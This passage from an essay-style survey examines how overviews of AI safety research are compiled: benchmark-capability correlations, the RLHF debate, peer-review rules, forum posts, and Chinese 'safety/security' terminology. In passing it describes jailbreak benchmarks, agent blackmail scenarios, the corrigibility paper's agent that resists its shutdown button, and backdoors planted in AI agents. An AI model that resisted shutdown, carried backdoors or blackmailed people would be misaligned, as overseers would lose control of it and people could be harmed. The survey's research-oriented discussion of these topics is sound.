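| Oversight of stronger systems | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Older adversarial text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 0.82; 0.66; 0.46 |
| Calibration (against accuracy on MMLU) | Brier score; RMS calibration error | 0.96; 0.20 |
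| Bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.33; 0.29; −0.37 |
| Jailbreaks | GCG; human-written; TAP | −0.28; −0.31; −0.43 |
| Behaviour | MACHIAVELLI; sycophancy | −0.50; −0.67 |
| Weapons-related knowledge | WMDP chemistry; cybersecurity; biology | −0.81; −0.86; −0.88 |

The paper concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities. The table supports this, with ten of the 20 measures above 0.4 if WMDP counts as one benchmark.

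The results often differ within a subject. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, and more capable models do better on it. But more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat whatever answer the user seems to want. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measurements to support it.

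Robustness measures also differ in whether they track capability. Scores on tests built from misspelled or reworded text mostly do, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, doesn't. For image models, too, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with performance on naturally confusing photographs but −0.42 with resistance to deliberately altered images.

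Whether a calibration measure also rewards capability depends on its formula. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probability and the actual outcome. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a Brier score based only on whether each answer is right is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero for both.

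Ren and colleagues say that developers use such benchmarks misleadingly. BBQ, a bias test, has one set of questions in which the passage doesn't give the answer and another in which it does. The second set, included for comparison, mostly tests reading, and scores on it have a correlation of 0.77 with general capabilities. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the second set as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

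The figure of "around half" depends on treating negative correlations as low. This makes sense if the worry is that companies will present a bigger model as a safer one, but less sense if the question is whether a benchmark measures something other than capability. The WMDP correlation of −0.88 for biology is among the strongest in the table, and a company could improve its WMDP score by releasing a less knowledgeable model. In absolute value, 14 of the 20 measures have correlations above 0.4.

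Ren and colleagues say that using base models generally doesn't change their analysis markedly, but their appendix has some large exceptions. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, it was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. The chat models' later training may have changed how safety relates to capability.

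### Newer models

Researchers have since tested models from 2025 and 2026, but with different benchmarks and measures of capability, so these studies are only partial replications. The closest to a full replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave reliable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlations for privacy and unsafe behaviour were strongly negative.

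The team also analysed the 27 models from before October 2024 separately from the 26 later ones, and the findings held in both groups. Much of what Ren and colleagues saw therefore wasn't limited to older models. The two sets of results for bias could be compatible despite appearing to conflict. Ren and colleagues found mostly low correlations between bias benchmarks and capability, but bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other that even a modest correlation with capability could be stronger.

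BBQ was again a problem because its accuracy score was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

They also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they had the same scoring format than if they covered the same subject. TruthfulQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, like many capability benchmarks, while the jailbreak tests score free-form answers, so format may account for some of the difference between them in the earlier study. Format can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also use free-form answers and still had high correlations.

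Tests of agents give weaker and less consistent results. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and checked how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and how well they resisted jailbreaks. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' inclination towards dangerous actions with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) covers eight models that operate a phone for the user.

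| Study | Capability measure | Safety measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA | Avoids blackmail and leaks | −0.44 with 21 models, −0.16 with 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA | Resists jailbreaks | 0.08 with 21 models, 0.34 with 41 |
| *PropensityBench* | LMArena rating | Avoids dangerous actions | About 0.10 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Ordinary phone tasks | Chooses safely when it takes a relevant action | 0.24 |

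The last two rows use Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of ranks. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena, so the same voting system is an alignment benchmark in one study and a capability measure in another. Someone compiling an overview who wants to separate safety from capability has to decide how to classify the voting system before calculating any correlations.

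The phone study also separates caution from incompetence. An agent might avoid sending money to a fraudster only because it can't find the payment screen, so the researchers looked only at cases in which a model took some relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but Claude chose safely in 88.0% of these cases and MobileAgent in 31.4%.

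Two other papers from 2026 also report cases where more capable models were less safe. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how 15 models handle human rights in people's actual circumstances, scores capability and avoiding harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several groups have found more capable models to be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave, though it did not check those results.

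These correlations can depend on the scoring rule, so citations should include it. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that its main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also a poor guide because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher F1 than five of the 21 models.

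### What a correlation can't settle

Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property can matter even if it improves with scale, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve and leave the others to the companies that are scaling up anyway. They appeal to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer ones that don't.

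This advice is sensible if scaling will solve the problem soon enough and completely enough, but a rank correlation can't show that it will. Suppose the five toy models, from least to most capable, comply with 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of dangerous requests. The rank correlation between safety and capability is 1, yet the most capable model still complies with one dangerous request in ten. People may also keep using the weaker models for years because they are cheaper.

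The advice is also about what to work on next. A funder may well decide that truthfulness research needs no more grants, but someone describing last year's research can still list a low-priority paper as safety research without recommending more of it.

Correlations across models also don't show what a method does to a particular model. Suppose a new training method raises every toy model's score on benchmark A by ten points without changing the models' capabilities. The order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 0.9, even though the method improved only safety. Conversely, a method might raise a score on a benchmark that has no correlation with capability while also making the model much better at programming.

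The fair test is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method. The invented preprint about a chatbot that repeats stereotypes would do fairly well, because the retrained chatbot resisted most of the trick prompts and its score on the general-knowledge test rose only slightly. A rule against any capability gain would exclude the paper because of that slight rise, but a rule that weighs safety gains against capability gains would probably include it.

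Ren and colleagues say that the Brier score can work well for comparing methods on a single model, but they object that researchers don't stick to such norms. For example, early researchers on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, and later ones gradually stopped using them. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a weaker reason to exclude a paper that includes the comparison, since someone compiling an overview can look at its results.

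However, a classifier like ETO's can apply the test only if the abstract reports both results, and Arb Research's team had too little time per link to check every paper.

A benchmark can also represent a field poorly. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is useful for this research because non-experts can't easily check the answers. An experiment might test whether non-experts judge the answers better after hearing two models debate. More capable models unsurprisingly answer GPQA questions better, but that is little evidence of whether the debate helped. Ren and colleagues are more convincing when they say that current benchmarks don't isolate the safety part of this research, and that some of the research has turned into ordinary work on mathematical reasoning.

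They acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

Finally, Ren and colleagues' approach would gradually stop counting the field's successes as safety research, as Riedel and Deibel's counterfactual test does. Ren and colleagues want researchers to find techniques that make safety improve with scale. If a technique does this, the correlation rises and later work on it no longer counts as safety.

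### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF may be the largest success of this kind, though it may not have been a success for safety at all. Critics within the safety community said that it had made models more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones, and that it covered up bad behaviour without removing the cause, which could make people less likely to look for a real solution. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended his work against these criticisms in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

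Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. If safety researchers had held it back, he thought, people would have underestimated models for longer, and the eventual change would have been more abrupt.

He argued for RLHF research as a first step. The simplest plausible way to align a system is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. Researchers need a working version of this before they can study what goes wrong when people can no longer judge the actions well. But he didn't think such research was automatically good, and he rejected the assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

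The *Safetywashing* results give Christiano's commercial argument a little support. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, so the quality of the underlying model accounts for a good part of what people like. But MT-Bench doesn't measure sales or investment. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, came out two months before his post and drew enormous attention. Nobody knows how a chatbot trained only by imitation would have done in 2022, so the size of RLHF's commercial effect remains a matter of judgement.

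Critics and defenders disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm, but an overview doesn't have to settle this, since a project can aim at safety and still turn out badly. Under the Safety Conception, Christiano's work counts because he meant it to reduce harm. Under the rule about general capabilities, the answer depends on the particular paper. A team that uses RLHF to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, without changing its other abilities, has a good claim to be doing safety research, but a team that uses it to produce better summaries doesn't.

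### What happens to the headcount

Whether overviews count this research greatly affects estimates of how many people work on AI safety. The *Shallow review* lists more than 500 full-time staff working on iterative alignment, which includes RLHF and similar methods, but qualifies the figure with "in some sense". The same employee might work on getting a model to refuse questions about weapons one week and on the style of its code the next.

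Suppose, purely for illustration, that all other safety research employs 600 people, 150 of them in interpretability:

| How the compiler counts iterative alignment | Total staff | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 people | 1,100 | 14% |
| One-third of their time | About 767 | 20% |
| Not at all | 600 | 25% |

Interpretability looks almost twice as prominent in the last row as in the first, although nobody has changed jobs. The total also falls by nearly half, which would matter to an official assessing whether the field is short of people.

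Including or excluding iterative alignment would hardly change a count of publications, because it accounts for less than 3% of the links in the *Shallow review*. Someone could therefore measure the field by its papers without deciding whether RLHF belongs in it, but would have to decide that before measuring the field by staff.

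## Peer-review rules, forum posts and agent foundations

Some compilers of overviews count mainly peer-reviewed research, which other specialists have judged and a journal or conference has accepted. This saves the compilers from having to judge every paper themselves. Although the rule isn't about subject matter, it affects which subjects an overview covers, because researchers who study different problems also publish in different places.

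Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's work is a good test of this because they relied mostly on peer-reviewed papers and drew a conclusion about the whole field. They argue that AI safety is about much more than existential risk, so the field should welcome people with other motives.

### What the search words selected

Their database search required an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to some stage in a system's life. Many words met the last requirement, including "model", "system", "data" and "train", and nearly all machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of them. The search results therefore depended mostly on the three safety-related word stems.

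Judging by the titles of some papers in their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh interpreted their requirement of a safety motive generously. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if a few bad measurements don't much affect its results, and the review includes a paper on outliers in industrial data and another on software that picks out names in text despite mislabelled examples. In semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a method is called "safe" if the unlabelled examples don't make it less accurate. The review cites at least three papers on such methods.

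They sorted the 383 papers by type of risk. From most to least common, the types were:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring, which includes much interpretability research
3. system misspecification, such as wrong requirements for what a system should do
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes RLHF
5. unsafe exploration, when a system tries harmful actions while it learns
6. adversarial attacks
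7. non-stationary distributions, when the data change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting shutdown

A search for "robust" naturally finds papers about noise and outliers, so they may rank first more because of the search term than because they are common in the field. Discrimination is not among the eight types, perhaps because the search misses many fairness papers. The review therefore probably understates the variety its authors argue for.

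The number of search results is also surprisingly low. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022 alone. If just 1% of those used one of the three stems, the search should have returned about 12,000 papers, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report 2,666 for all years. The lack of preprints in the databases explains part of the gap. Still, "robust" is so common in machine learning that the search probably had another limit that they don't describe.

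### How much of the conclusion holds

The 383 papers show that many researchers have published work on preventing failures in existing AI systems, and this holds regardless of what the search missed. But the papers can't show what share of safety research is about existential risk, because the search left out the forums where many people who worry about it publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that safety research often appears first in preprints and that forums such as LessWrong are central for certain communities. They urge caution in interpreting the findings and call for later reviews to include such work.

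Kasirzadeh (2025) omits this caution in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for a policy audience. She reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, but doesn't mention the forums. She also calls all 383 papers peer-reviewed, whereas the review describes them as "primarily" peer-reviewed and cites several preprints and unpublished articles.

Because of its search words and its broad reading of safety, the review counts engineers who wrote about outliers in industrial data and may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Its conclusion is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that reading, such as someone who thinks AI safety is about catastrophe, even if they accept every number in the review.

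The case for a plural field needs other reasons, and Kasirzadeh gives several. Lawmakers can write rules for failures they can observe without deciding whether superintelligence is coming. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of making speculative pledges about doomsday.

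She also answers the objection that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She says that aircraft inspection developed over decades as people learned from failures, and that AI regulation could develop the same way. This plan is sensible for failures that people survive and can study, but less convincing for extinction, since people who fear it usually argue that there may be no second attempt.

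### Why agent foundations loses the most

A peer-review rule probably excludes a larger share of agent foundations than of any other major kind of safety research, because so much agent foundations work appears only on forums. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. That figure depends on who answered and covers safety research in general, but theorists probably rely on the forum more than experimenters do.

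Agent foundations work is also hard for an outside reviewer to judge. A reviewer can check whether a new defence against jailbreaks blocks more attacks than older ones. But there is no benchmark for a theorist's attempt to define what it means for an agent to reason about a world that includes the agent. Forum readers argue in the comments about whether the definition handles awkward cases and leaves them less confused, which is hard to convert into a score.

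John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is a critique of the field posted on LessWrong. In a reply, one forum user proposed that funders support research according to forecasts of how much the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, would like it five years later. This would be a kind of peer review with MIRI as the only reviewer.

Conceptual work is also hard to fit into a machine-learning conference paper. Reviewers usually want a complete result in a few pages, often with experiments, but conceptual work can take years and end in a list of failed approaches. A theorist who lives on grants may have little reason to spend weeks turning a forum post into a paper when most of the people who would use it have already read the post.

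The review does include theoretical work when it was published in a suitable venue. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, from the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, on what happens when an agent can modify its own code. They also cite several similar papers from the same conference series. Most of this work falls under undesirable behaviour, though that is still the smallest of their eight categories.

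### One paper in five overviews

In "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper on agent foundations, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong imagine an agent that has a shutdown button and chooses whatever action best serves its goal. Being switched off would stop the agent from achieving its goal, so it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If the designers reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself.

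"Corrigibility" tries to balance the two rewards so that the agent is indifferent to the shutdown button. But an indifferent agent has little reason to keep the button working, or to build the same shutdown behaviour into any new systems it creates. The paper presents no proposal that meets all its requirements, and it leaves the problem open.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included the paper and listed it as one of two influential works on undesirable behaviour. They could have found it in two ways. Its abstract mentions "AI" and "safely", which would satisfy the first two layers of the search if the databases indexed the workshop. One of their 11 starting papers, a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell and two co-authors, also cites it. Presenting it at a workshop therefore mattered a good deal, as the last column below shows.

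| Overview | The actual 2015 workshop paper | The same text only as an Alignment Forum post, within the overview's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | In | Out: no forum posts |
| ETO | Out: too early | Unlikely to be in the database |
| Silva | Out: too early | Out: conference papers only |
| *Shallow review* | Out: too early | In |
| Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research* | Probably out: apparently on neither the forum nor arXiv | In |

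The systematic review would lose one of its two main examples of undesirable behaviour if the paper that supplied it had not gone to the workshop, even if its arguments were the same. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, analysed Alignment Forum posts together with arXiv papers.

### A collection that includes the forum

Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, so forum posts made up about three-quarters of the total. They used a program to group the texts by similarity and then named the groups. The largest group, "alignment foundations", had 988 texts, or about 35% of the total. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

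This is the best available evidence that leaving out forums changes the mix of subjects as well as the number of works. Keeping only the arXiv papers would remove most of the collection and a disproportionate amount of its theory. A strict peer-review rule would remove even more, because arXiv doesn't require peer review either.

The numbers still make the forum look more important than it is in some ways. A post can be a few paragraphs written in an afternoon, while a paper may take several people a year. Nearly everything on the Alignment Forum is also about alignment, so a dataset can include all of it, but an arXiv paper is included only if someone recognises it as relevant. Kirchner and colleagues had trouble with this. Their data seemed to show that researchers were posting fewer alignment papers on arXiv, but in their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current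 AI Alignment Research*, they explain that the decline was spurious and that they had fixed the published dataset.

The grouping could also reflect writing style. Forum posts are often informal essays, and a program that compares wording may group essays together even when they are about different problems. If so, some of the 988 items are in "alignment foundations" because of their style.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to look for alignment papers missing from their collection. Its AUC was 0.75, which means it would rank a random relevant paper above a random irrelevant one three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. The classifier is useful for suggesting papers to a human reader, but it would make too many mistakes to compile an overview by itself.

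### Arguments for a peer-review rule

Peer review means that people who had no part in the work have checked it. Most people who compile overviews can't assess a proof about decision theory and a new training method equally well, so they have good reason to rely on specialists. Forum readers also check work, but they choose what to read, and many share the author's assumptions.

Outside reviewers also tend to ask how a paper relates to earlier work. In her reply to *The Field of AI Alignment*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, credits MIRI with important progress and considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential. But she thinks MIRI was something of an echo chamber and engaged too little with prior research, partly out of hubris. Conference reviewers might not have understood MIRI's ideas, but they would probably have complained about missing references.

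A systematic review is also easier to repeat. Another team can enter the same query in the same databases and compare the results, but it can't repeat a search that relied on a compiler's memory of a year on Twitter. The review has to describe its search fully for this to work, and 2,666 is suspiciously low for the query that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe. Forum posts can also be part of a repeatable search if the compilers publish a list of the posts and their reasons for keeping or rejecting each one.

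### Arguments against it

The most obvious drawback of requiring peer review is delay. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search in November 2023, and their review then went through peer review itself. By the time Kasirzadeh presented the published version to a policy audience in May 2025, even the newest papers in it were more than 18 months old. Some had waited months for acceptance before the search began. Alignment researchers who post on a forum can get comments the same day.

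Reviewers' tastes can also keep out important ideas. In a reply to Wentworth, Leo Gao recalled that people in machine learning used to look down on making language models bigger because it wasn't novel. He said that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that almost nobody noticed a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. He also said that the GPT-3 paper got little attention, but this is a poor example because the paper won a best-paper award at a leading conference that year. His other examples are about academics' opinions and attention, not rejected submissions, so they only suggest that peer review would have been a poor guide.

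Leaving out preprints is harder to justify, because a company or a small nonprofit may post a careful experiment on arXiv and never submit it to a journal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found some important work through snowball sampling, including "Risks from Learned Optimization", a preprint on whether training can produce a system with goals of its own. But snowball sampling favours preprints that academics already know.

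Journals also tend to reject studies that looked for an effect and didn't find one (null results). A commenter on Wentworth's post said that cognitive neuroscientists wasted a lot of effort repeating studies that others had tried but never reported. Alignment researchers can post failures on a forum without anyone's permission, but the same commenter suspects they still report failures less often than progress.

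Including only peer-reviewed work is generally a poor way to survey AI safety, though it is reasonable for an overview of peer-reviewed research. To keep the benefits of peer review while covering more of the field, an overview could list forum posts separately, perhaps only those that later researchers have used. Riedel and Deibel did something similar when they required blog posts to be notable. This would help include established ideas such as corrigibility but would still miss new ideas with few readers.

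### Legible work on legible problems

The *Shallow review* accepts forum posts freely. Its compilers also try to include early-stage work that is hard to explain, but say that they generally fail and mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". Work is legible in this sense if outsiders can easily see what the researchers did and whether it succeeded. The compilers describe a legible problem as one that somebody could already write a paper about.

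Their lists are consistent with this. The headings for theory, from agent foundations and corrigibility to research on how minds form concepts, together have about 65 outputs, while a single heading for attacking current models to see what they do has 57. Foundations alone made up more than a third of the items in the collection that Kirchner and colleagues analysed. The comparison is rough because the two overviews use different categories and cover different years. The field has also probably moved towards experiments on language models since 2022. But both overviews include forum posts, so a peer-review rule can't explain the difference.

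Accepting forum posts removes one obstacle for agent foundations, but others remain. An overview can include only written work that its compilers can access. Arb Research mostly leaves out private documents and Discord chats, where an early idea may remain for its first year. The compilers also have so little time per entry that they are more likely to give up on a confused but promising essay on agency than on a paper with a results table.

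### The streetlight complaint

Wentworth, whose own work is mostly theoretical, blames researchers' incentives for much the same pattern. He compares the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He says most safety researchers work on easy problems rather than the ones most likely to determine whether humanity survives.

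Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its answers are hard to check. She learns why the problem is difficult, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which models argue and a person judges them. He has some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything important, but that is hard to measure, and anyone can see his results.

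A third newcomer, Carol, reaches a central difficulty of ELK. If a system can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, they may never find out that something has gone wrong. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, has no idea where to start, and turns to an easier question. Wentworth says the reasons she gives afterwards hardly matter, because someone who has flinched from a hard problem can always find another justification.

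Wentworth argues that AI companies add to the problem, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer advisers whose theories can be made to fit that plan. He also blames recruitment from university effective altruism clubs. He wants people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and he wants them to have their own venues, such as the ILIAD theory conference, mostly separate from the current field.

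If the story about Alice and Bob is right, field overviews repeat the bias. Someone compiling an overview would list Bob's results under debate and find nothing from Alice. A newcomer would see an active agenda next to a nearly empty one and might reasonably join Bob, so overviews could strengthen the trend they appear only to describe.

But Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers to other posts for the argument. His model explains why lists fill up with tractable work, but not whether that is bad. He acknowledges that it would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

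### What the replies dispute

Some replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* challenged his facts. Someone familiar with admissions at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, wrote that only about 20% of its participants in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates. About half of all those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in the latest round, and student groups came sixth. MATS is only one programme, but a large one, and these figures don't fit his account of where researchers come from.

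Others thought he was wrong about which research is the dead end. One called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said alignment became grounded in reality only when people began to experiment with real machine-learning models. Theorists had sometimes assumed an agent with infinite computing power, or a strict boundary between its decisions and the outside world. A defender answered that scientists of every kind, including those who prove theorems about neural networks, study what happens at infinity. The defender added that agent foundations researchers were the ones who had tried to do without the assumption of a strict boundary, while most practitioners ignored the problem.

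The defender has a good point about the assumptions, but the harder criticism concerns feedback. A commenter with no background in the field wrote that theorists seem to have no reliable way to tell whether they are approaching something useful or just producing "cool math". One of Wentworth's supporters replied that people can tell whether such ideas make sense if they think hard enough. That isn't very reassuring, because theorists have thought hard and still disagree. Another reply pointed out that the lists of "core hard problems" Wentworth recommends differ. If the experts can't agree on which problems are central, some of them are probably persisting with the wrong ones, which is as wasteful as working under a streetlight.

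Several people defended the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, arguing that if the keys might be there, he has some chance of finding them, while in the dark he may have none. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just choosing problems that people can solve. Someone else replied that Wentworth was too confident about Bob, because theoretical objections to debate don't prove that an imperfect version would be useless.

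The dispute narrowed when Gao brought up interpretability. He thought it might be a first step towards a general solution or a dead end, and that nobody could know yet. Wentworth mostly agreed. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is among the most legible kinds of safety research, with dozens of entries in the *Shallow review*, so even Wentworth doesn't think legible work is always streetlighting.

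Illegible work doesn't deserve a place just because it is hard to judge, either. A compiler can't list every private attempt to understand agency, and many of those attempts are probably as confused as they look. But compilers can make some of the missing work visible. The *Shallow review* lists active organisations that published nothing that year and has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas. Several people who replied to Wentworth also urged researchers to write up their failures. If Alice posted a few pages on why she gave up on ELK, a compiler who accepted forum posts could list them beside Bob's results.

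## Chinese and other non-English research

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are English-language sites, so even an overview that includes forum posts covers mostly English work. The language gap matters most for China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, China publishes more AI research than any other country, and the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

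English overviews can omit Chinese safety research because it is written in Chinese, because the compilers don't follow the researchers who publish it in English, or because it goes by another name, often "security". Translation could help compilers include a Chinese technical standard, but not an English preprint they didn't look up.

### Research in Chinese

ETO limits the Research Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract because Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on Chinese-language publications, and because its database lacks many journals based in China. ETO says the rule leaves out a significant amount of research, and it advises against using the Almanac to draw firm conclusions about China's total output.

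The rule doesn't depend on the language of the main text, so an article in Chinese can count if it has an English abstract and the database covers the journal. ETO's database has records of a good deal of Japanese research, since Japanese is the most common language for titles after English, at 5%. But the Almanac drops any article without an English title or abstract.

Much Chinese writing on AI safety is published outside journals. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, covers some of it in an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. One issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, describes a standards body's 90-page report on AI agents, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Issue 24 covers a report in which researchers at a state-affiliated think tank acknowledge that people could lose control of very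 general AI, but rank this risk as a medium-to-low priority because they consider it unlikely in the near term. An official who wants to know how Chinese institutions see that risk would learn more from this ranking than from a long list of robustness papers.

Most overviews would exclude these documents even if they were translated. Arb Research leaves out standards and policy in any language, and Silva counted only conference papers. A compiler can test whether language is the obstacle by asking whether the same document would qualify if an American institution had published it in English.

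### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and appears in the usual terms for food safety, national security and cybersecurity. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, therefore covers AI security too. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia explains that safety means preventing broad harm from AI systems, whereas security means preventing people from attacking and compromising the systems. When a Chinese source could mean either, Concordia writes "AI safety/security", as does Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI.

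The double meaning affects which topics a Chinese report includes under AI safety. Ding translated part of a 2025 report on AI safety/security from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security. They discuss jailbreaks and "value alignment lapses", which most English-speaking compilers would recognise as safety topics. They also discuss information pollution, which would usually be classed as content moderation in English, and note that the news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content.

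Suppose a Chinese institute announces 100 papers on 人工智能安全: 40 on protecting data and servers, 30 on filtering illegal content, and 30 on how models behave. A journalist who translates the term as "AI safety" would report 100 safety papers, but someone compiling a list with a definition like Arb Research's might count only the 30 on model behavior. Concordia would leave out the 40 on data and servers. It also distinguishes content security from the safety of advanced models, and complains that several Chinese industry associations concentrate on content and data.

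Concordia excludes some research with a security element but keeps work on the use of advanced AI for cyberattacks or weapons and on whether models can withstand adversarial attacks.

The ambiguity can also hide safety research from someone who looks only for teams with "safety" in their names, because Chinese researchers have to pick an English word for their work. Concordia's list of key safety groups includes ByteDance's Responsible AI team and the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of whose professors worked on a study of the risks of AI agents in science. Concordia also cites several papers from the Societal AI team at Microsoft Research Asia.

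English translations of names can also mislead. In February 2025, China launched what it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the body's English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese name puts development before safety and has "research network" in place of "association". The Chinese name is more accurate, since the body consists of people already employed at existing institutions, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

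Even a reader who knows that the Chinese term can mean either "safety" or "security" has to check what a benchmark tests. CAICT's safety benchmark originally included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but Ding found that the early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, when a model makes things up. An overview that listed the benchmark as research on loss of control in 2024 would have needed a correction a year later. When CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, ChinAI called them "AI Safety Evaluations" in the headline and "AI Safety/Security Assessments" in the text.

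### English papers that compilers may not see

Much of the Chinese research that fits English-language definitions of safety is available in English. Chinese groups also compile overviews that English-speaking newcomers use, such as *AI Alignment*, the survey by Ji and colleagues. Its lead authors were at Peking University.

Other work that Concordia describes is similar to that of Western laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench has questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. A Tianjin University group tests models for "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and cooperation with other AI systems. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) in AI agents and found that the attacks often worked on agents that shop online or use software tools.

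Some of this research gets attention abroad. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included a ByteDance paper on unlearning in its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The newsletter Import AI covered a roughly 100-page study in which Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and noted that the findings were similar to those of Western laboratories.

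But the usual ways of compiling an overview make Chinese work easier to miss. A Chinese paper that discusses "value alignment" or "LLM security" might contain none of the three phrases that Arb Research searched for on arXiv. The team could still come across it on Twitter (now X), but the site is blocked in mainland China, so Chinese researchers have fewer chances to promote their work there.

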